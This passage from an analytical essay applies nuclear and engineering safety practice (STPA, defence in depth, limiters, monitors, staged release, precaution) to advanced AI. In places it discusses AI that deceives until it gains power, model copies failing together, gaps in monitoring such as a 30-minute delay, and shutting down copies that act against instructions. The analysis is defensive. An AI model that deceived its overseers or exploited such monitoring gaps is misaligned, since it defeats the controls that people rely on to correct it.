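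The commenters' case is strongest when the AI's job stays narrow. One of them suggests an AI that only produces mathematical proofs, which people can verify separately. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes well-defined procedures for assessing how safely a system performs in its intended environment. An AI that finds its own work in a changing economy has no intended environment in that sense.

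Another commenter hopes that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behaved well, they could keep the others in check, as human institutions do with unreliable people. This could work if the faults were confined to particular AIs. But copies of one model may all behave badly in the same 0.1% of situations, leaving no well-behaved majority to stop them.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that advanced AI would have to work the first time. They expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has done well in less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility.

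A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important but ordinary engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to detect deception. They also favour methods from conventional safety engineering, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that research could settle the question.

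A risk that may be zero can still justify a margin. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the overall risk is 5% until someone finds out which it is.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that people will adopt advanced AI slowly and that controls are enough without ensuring that the AI has the right goals. Gradual adoption also doesn't protect against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

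### Accidents without a failed part

Leveson doubts margins for a different reason: a system can have an accident even when every part of it works correctly. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both did what their designers intended, so stronger legs or more powerful engines would not have prevented the crash.

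Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it. Her method of hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Ask how each control action could be dangerous: if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.
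4. Work out what could cause this.

Answering these questions about an order to shut down an AI agent requires looking beyond the model. The order might come too late because managers want to finish urgent work, or because an alert is waiting in a queue.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried STPA on an AI agent working inside a company and identified causes of accidents that a less structured analysis might miss, including organisational and human ones. The trial doesn't show how much better STPA is, because Mylius compared the results with a sketched safety argument and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. More practical evidence comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google concluded that doing the analysis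 earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the controls that AI companies describe publicly. For example, the companies identify someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but no counterpart who can restrict it. The researchers also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough. At an invented rate of one action per second, an agent could take 1,800 actions in that time. A larger margin on the model's capability score would not shorten the delay.

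STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, so it can't determine how large a margin should be. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, stress that an AI can work exactly as trained and still create a hazard. They leave open whether the method could be applied to AGI. Carlucci and colleagues used one method that assumes nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

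A commenter on Byrnes's essay sees Leveson's approach as a way around the missing specification, because engineers only have to specify the outcomes they don't want. If lightning would destroy a device, they can keep it indoors during thunderstorms. This works because they know what lightning does and can keep the device away from it. With AGI, they would have to identify the dangerous states in advance and reliably keep the AI out of them, so Byrnes's objection to "don't break the law" applies here too.

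### Disagreements about facts and about kinds of system

The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly affect each other. Others replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues think the two sides were describing different kinds of system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so that one mistake doesn't immediately cause another. The Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 highly critical components, and over 3,000 of them flew with waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved.

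Much of the dispute between Byrnes and his critics arises because they have different systems in mind. The commenters who want reliable narrow tools, and those who point to chatbot specifications, are mostly thinking of systems like today's. Byrnes means an AI that could found and run a company by itself for years, and he doubts that it will be a language model. Established engineering practice could work well for systems like today's and still be impossible to apply to the kind Byrnes describes. Leveson's point applies to both, since people and software can interact badly however capable the AI is.

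Other disagreements are about facts. Developers could already measure how often copies of a model fail on the same prompts, and whether their safeguards weaken over time. It is harder to find out whether a deceptive AI would give itself away in unimportant work, because an honest AI and a patient deceptive one would both behave well.

Byrnes also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. If they are right, developers will never build the kind of AI that worries Byrnes. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observes that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. A chatbot's behavior is therefore unlikely to change either side's mind. Letting an AI system run a business unsupervised for a long time would be a more informative test,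 but if Byrnes is right, running that test would itself be dangerous.

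## Limiting the damage when the worst case is unknown

Engineers who can't tell how bad the worst case is can still plan for their defences to fail, and they can keep the parts they understand least away from anything dangerous. If these measures aren't enough, they can decide not to build the system.

### Defence in depth

The IAEA counts five layers of protection in a nuclear plant, each meant to work when the one before it has failed:

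1. Build well and operate cautiously, so that faults are rare.
2. Detect faults and correct them before they become accidents.
3. Control the accidents in the design basis with emergency equipment.
4. If the core melts anyway, keep the radioactive material inside the containment.
5. If some escapes, protect the people nearby, for example by evacuating them.

The last two layers depend much less on predicting the accident than the third does. An evacuation plan is useful whether an earthquake or an operator's mistake damaged the core.

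The layers also need to fail independently. Gürpinar, Godoy and Johnson (2015), in *Considerations for Beyond Design Basis External Hazards in NPP Safety Analysis*, point out that large natural hazards are the main threat to this independence, because one flood can disable several layers at once. In 2012 the IAEA began to ask for an adequate margin on whatever is ultimately needed to prevent a large radioactive release, even in events worse than the design basis. Under its earlier requirements, designers could use best estimates to show that the containment would hold. Gürpinar and colleagues see this change as a shift in emphasis from preventing accidents to containing them.

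Designers of new American nuclear plants must show with high confidence that the plant would probably survive an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the one in its design basis. The European figure is 1.4. For the equipment that contains an accident, Gürpinar and colleagues suggest increasing the part of the margin above 1 by half, which gives factors of about 2 and 1.6. That equipment would then have a good chance of surviving an earthquake that had already wrecked the plant's earlier defences.

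### A plant without power

After Fukushima, American regulators wanted plants to prepare for events beyond the design basis, but there is no upper limit on how severe such events can be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2019) therefore specified the damage instead of the event, much as the 1962 siting rule had specified a melted core. Rule 50.155 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires operators to assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and its normal access to the river, sea or other heat sink. They must be able to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel cool and the containment working, at every reactor on the site at once, for as long as necessary.

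Operators of existing plants typically do this in three phases. They begin with installed equipment, such as pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere. Their timetable assumes the reactor has been at full power for 100 days, which means the fuel gives off a lot of heat and they have little time. Many of the instructions are flexible guidelines, since nobody knows which equipment will survive.

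Commenters disagreed about whether plants should assume that the batteries had failed too. Those in favor thought that anything less would ignore the lessons of Fukushima. The NRC let operators assume working batteries when planning their timetable, but its guidance also calls for a fallback in which workers run a steam-driven pump by hand and read the instruments with portable meters.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that a worse event is always possible, such as a meteorite impact. A more ordinary weakness is that operators only have to give the emergency equipment reasonable protection against natural events as severe as those in the design basis. A flood higher than the design flood could therefore wash away the pumps meant to deal with it.

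The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had proposed a stricter rule that would have required operators to account for newly recalculated flood and earthquake hazards and to hold regular drills. It dropped both requirements because it thought its earlier orders already gave adequate protection, and it handles the recalculated hazards plant by plant. Its guidance still includes drills every eight years, although one commenter had asked for every three because skills fade. The NRC had estimated the initial cost of a version that included the recalculated hazards at about $128 million. The final rule cost about $7.2 million, on top of what plants had already spent to follow the orders.

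### Cliff edges

A "cliff edge" is a point where slightly worse conditions cause far greater harm. The Fukushima nuclear plant faced one hazard with a cliff edge, the tsunami, and one without, the earthquake. The earthquake shook the plant much harder than the calculations had allowed for, yet the plant's basic safety functions very probably still worked. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later and disabled most of the power supply. Damage usually increases gradually with stronger shaking, whereas water does almost no damage until it reaches the electrical equipment.

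Engineers can look for a cliff edge without knowing the worst possible flood. They can raise the assumed water level in small steps and note where the damage jumps. They may then be able to make that jump happen at a higher water level, for instance by putting the generators in watertight rooms.

Gürpinar and colleagues want larger margins for hazards that have cliff edges, come with little warning, have poor data or can hit a whole site. For an imaginary plant, they score eight hazards from 1 to 5 on seven such criteria. Coastal flooding scores highest with 27 points, just ahead of volcanoes with 26, while earthquakes get 20. The criteria are weighted equally, which is arbitrary. If cliff edges counted double, coastal flooding would have 32 points and earthquakes 21. The ranking helps decide where to add margin first, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

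### Confining an AI component

Nuclear regulators have applied similar thinking to AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, acknowledges that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. The paper, which isn't formal guidance, therefore relies on the surrounding system for safety. If conventional equipment limits what the AI can do, and everything within those limits is safe, safety doesn't depend on the AI working correctly.

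Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that a safety consultancy wrote for the British regulator, gives the example of a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The same idea works for a cooling pump in a chemical plant. If an AI sets the pump's speed to save electricity, a simple limiter can keep the speed between 80% and 100% of the maximum. The AI's worst case was unknown without the limiter, but now the worst it can do is run the pump at 80% indefinitely or switch between the two limits as fast as the motor allows, and engineers can test both. They can also add a separate thermostat, with its own wiring, that shuts the plant down if it overheats.

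The limiter wastes electricity on cold days. A pump's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running at 80% speed takes about 51% of full power. On a cold day 60% speed might be enough, which would take only 22%. The limiter makes the plant use more than twice as much electricity as it needs on those days, though still only half of what it would use without the AI. A wider range would save more electricity, but the engineers would have to prove more behaviour safe.

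Adelard adds that a random number generator would be just as safe inside such limits, so the owner still has to show that the AI does the job better than a simpler controller.

Aircraft designers have used this approach for complicated software that wasn't AI. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described how the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller, backed up by a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under Sha's principle, the aircraft should stay within the conditions from which the simpler controller can recover. Pilots benefit from the sophisticated controller while it works, but they give up any manoeuvre that would take the aircraft outside those conditions.

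A backup can also become inadequate if the AI relies on it too often. Suppose the thermostat in the chemical plant fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the AI lets the plant overheat once a year, the chance of an accident is 0.1% a year. If it does so every week, the chance is about 5%, even though the thermostat is just as reliable. The three regulators give a similar example in which an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then breaks down more often, which forces the reactor to shut down more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems. An engineer who looked only at the wiring would think the AI harmless, because it has no connection to the reactor's controls.

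### When a simple limit isn't enough

A limiter works for one pump because the pump's speed is a single number. For harder tasks, engineers can use monitors, which check the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs and hand control to a backup when they detect a problem. Adelard expects the backup will usually be a person, because a conventional program that could do the AI's job would have made the AI unnecessary. For the same reason, a monitor can often check whether an output is safe but not whether it is correct.

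Each kind of monitor has its own difficulty. A camera system may have been tested only in good light, and "good light" is hard to define for a program whose only input is the image. It may be easier to install lamps and a light sensor. Many AI systems output a confidence score, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability, since it comes from the component being checked.

Some tasks allow a much better check. If conventional software can test each design an AI proposes, the AI can be useful even when 99 out of 100 designs fail.

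The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a trial in which British regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI before any formal application. In one, an AI would examine X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found an unacceptable defect, but would only periodically check those it had cleared. This saves the most work, but the dangerous mistakes, which are missed defects, would all be among the images that people check least. If the AI clears 10,000 images, including five with defects it missed, and the radiographer rechecks 1 in 20, there is a 77% chance that the radiographer finds none of the five.

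The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing those that experience shows are unnecessary. If an AI inspects images of welds, a radiographer could recheck every image at first to find out how often the AI misses a defect. This approach is sensible for a fixed system that examines one kind of weld. It would be less reassuring if the owner kept replacing the AI, because each new version could miss different defects.

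Adelard doubts that the approach can cover an AI that plans long sequences of actions by itself. Nobody could list all the sequences, let alone check them, so a monitor could react only after the system had become unsafe. Until people can assure the AI itself, Adelard expects such systems to be acceptable only where everything they might do is harmless, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

### Limits on frontier models

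Frontier models fall mostly into that last category, but their owners can still limit some of their actions. If a company gives an AI agent a payment card with a $500 limit, the agent can't spend more than $500, whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or the agent's own aims. Ten thousand copies with the same fault could spend $5 million, so the company also needs a limit on the total. But a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from leaking customers' data or persuading someone to do something dangerous. If the company blocked every way the agent could cause harm, the agent could do little useful work.

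AI companies could also apply the reasoning behind rule 50.155. They could assume that every copy of a model has started to act against instructions at the same moment, whatever the cause, and check whether staff could shut the copies down and restore the affected systems without the model's help. A company that relies on its own models to write code and watch for intruders might find that its staff couldn't, just as a plant whose emergency pumps all ran on mains power couldn't cope with a blackout.

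A company could also look for cliff edges by repeating a test of a dangerous skill with ten times as many attempts, or with better tools than most users have. If the success rate rose from 2% to 3%, a moderate error in the original test would matter little. If it rose to 40%, the company would know that its model was close to an edge, even if it didn't know how much damage an attacker could eventually do.

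### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage by giving a new model to only a few users at first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave the selected organisations about two months to find and fix flaws before the public could use a model of that class.

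This kind of delay is valuable because defenders can use it to repair flaws without knowing what the worst attack would be. A repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, however skilled. Delay helps less where repairs are slow, as with old industrial equipment, or where no repair exists, as with people's susceptibility to persuasion.

A small release also tests the system, but it is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If 1 in 100,000 users would try a particular attack, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including any of them. A release to 100 million people would include about 1,000. Organisations are selected for a small release because they are less likely than the public to contain attackers, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

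Staged release protects even less against a model that might itself be dangerous, because the developer has to run the model before anyone can test it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a model that is very good at manipulating people. Its testers would be the first exposed to it, and they couldn't confirm they were safe from it until they had finished testing.

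If something goes wrong, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Withdrawal works best when the harm builds slowly and somebody notices it early. It doesn't remove malicious software the model has already written, or make people forget what it taught them. It also becomes more disruptive as more hospitals and businesses depend on the model, so a company may hesitate longest over its most widely used product.

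None of this is possible once anyone can download the model's parameters, whether the developer or a thief published them. The remaining protections then lie outside the model, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, software updates and stocks of vaccines. They work against every model, including those from careless developers, but somebody has to put them in place before they are needed.

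### Deciding whether to go ahead

If the remaining danger is too great, a developer can refuse to build or release the model. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the choice to sitting in a taxi with two relatives as a bridge starts to open ahead. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. With AI, the possible benefits and losses are both much larger, but nobody knows the probability of the loss, and the companies haven't asked the people they would be putting at risk.

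One way to decide is to compare expected losses, as van Dantzig did for dikes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls a lot for a single product. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Counting 10¹⁶ possible future people makes the problem worse, because the same one-in-a-million chance then amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, and even extremely small risks start to look unacceptable. Häggström considers that argument unnecessary at the current level of risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

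The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not stop AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of causing human extinction, partly because AI might save people from other disasters. Häggström, following Aaronson, calls the extinction risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

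However, the risks may not be independent. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces treacherous models, the releases share much of their risk, and the total risk grows more slowly with each release. A developer would need a reason to believe this before using it to justify a higher limit.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Expected losses are hard to use when the probabilities are little more than guesses. The maximin rule, which doesn't use probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If releasing a model could end in extinction and waiting could at worst slow medical progress, a developer following the rule would wait.

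The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 how badly this can go in ordinary life. Someone in New York has a dull job offer there and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin recommends the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job would be. (It also has trouble with the dull job, since a car might hit the person on the way to work.)

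The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the mild version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, or forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

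Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others. Waiting to release an AI model also has risks, such as diseases that go uncured and rivals that take less care.

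The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Building on the work of John Rawls, he would use maximin only when several conditions hold:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
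- The threats they consider are realistic, which excludes mere fantasies.

This largely answers Sunstein's objection. The conditions don't apply to a flight to Chicago, because airlines have good accident statistics and the better job matters to the traveller. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes in some cases, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

Advanced AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about probabilities. Experts disagree about whether the threat is realistic, but it is hard to dismiss as a fantasy when several leading developers have publicly warned of it. The condition about gains is the most doubtful. Someone with an incurable illness cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine, and may not live long enough to benefit from a cautious approach.

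### The cost of waiting

A rough calculation shows how much a one-year delay to advanced AI would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 in 20 of those deaths, and the delay would postpone this benefit by a year. The delay would then lead to 3 million more deaths, equal to about 1 in 2,700 of the people alive. Counting only the lives of people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 2,700, or 0.037 percentage points.

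Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept the delay if a year of safety work would remove even 1/270 of the danger, but someone who puts it at one in a million should not, because the delay would cause far more deaths than it could prevent. Most of the disagreement about waiting comes from estimates of the risk, and little from the value of the benefits. Even if AI would prevent four times as many deaths, cutting the risk by only 0.15 percentage points would justify the delay.

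The calculation assumes that people use the year to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise, a pause would postpone the danger along with the benefits. The calculation also treats the delay as a collective decision, although a company can decide only for itself. If a careful company stops and its customers move to a careless one, the overall risk may rise. Häggström thinks this reasoning helps explain why companies continue but doesn't excuse them. He wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements, so that waiting doesn't depend on one company's restraint.

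That would also deal with part of Häggström's complaint about consent. Giving each of 8 billion people a veto would stop almost every large project, and anything less leaves some people exposed to a risk they never accepted. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.
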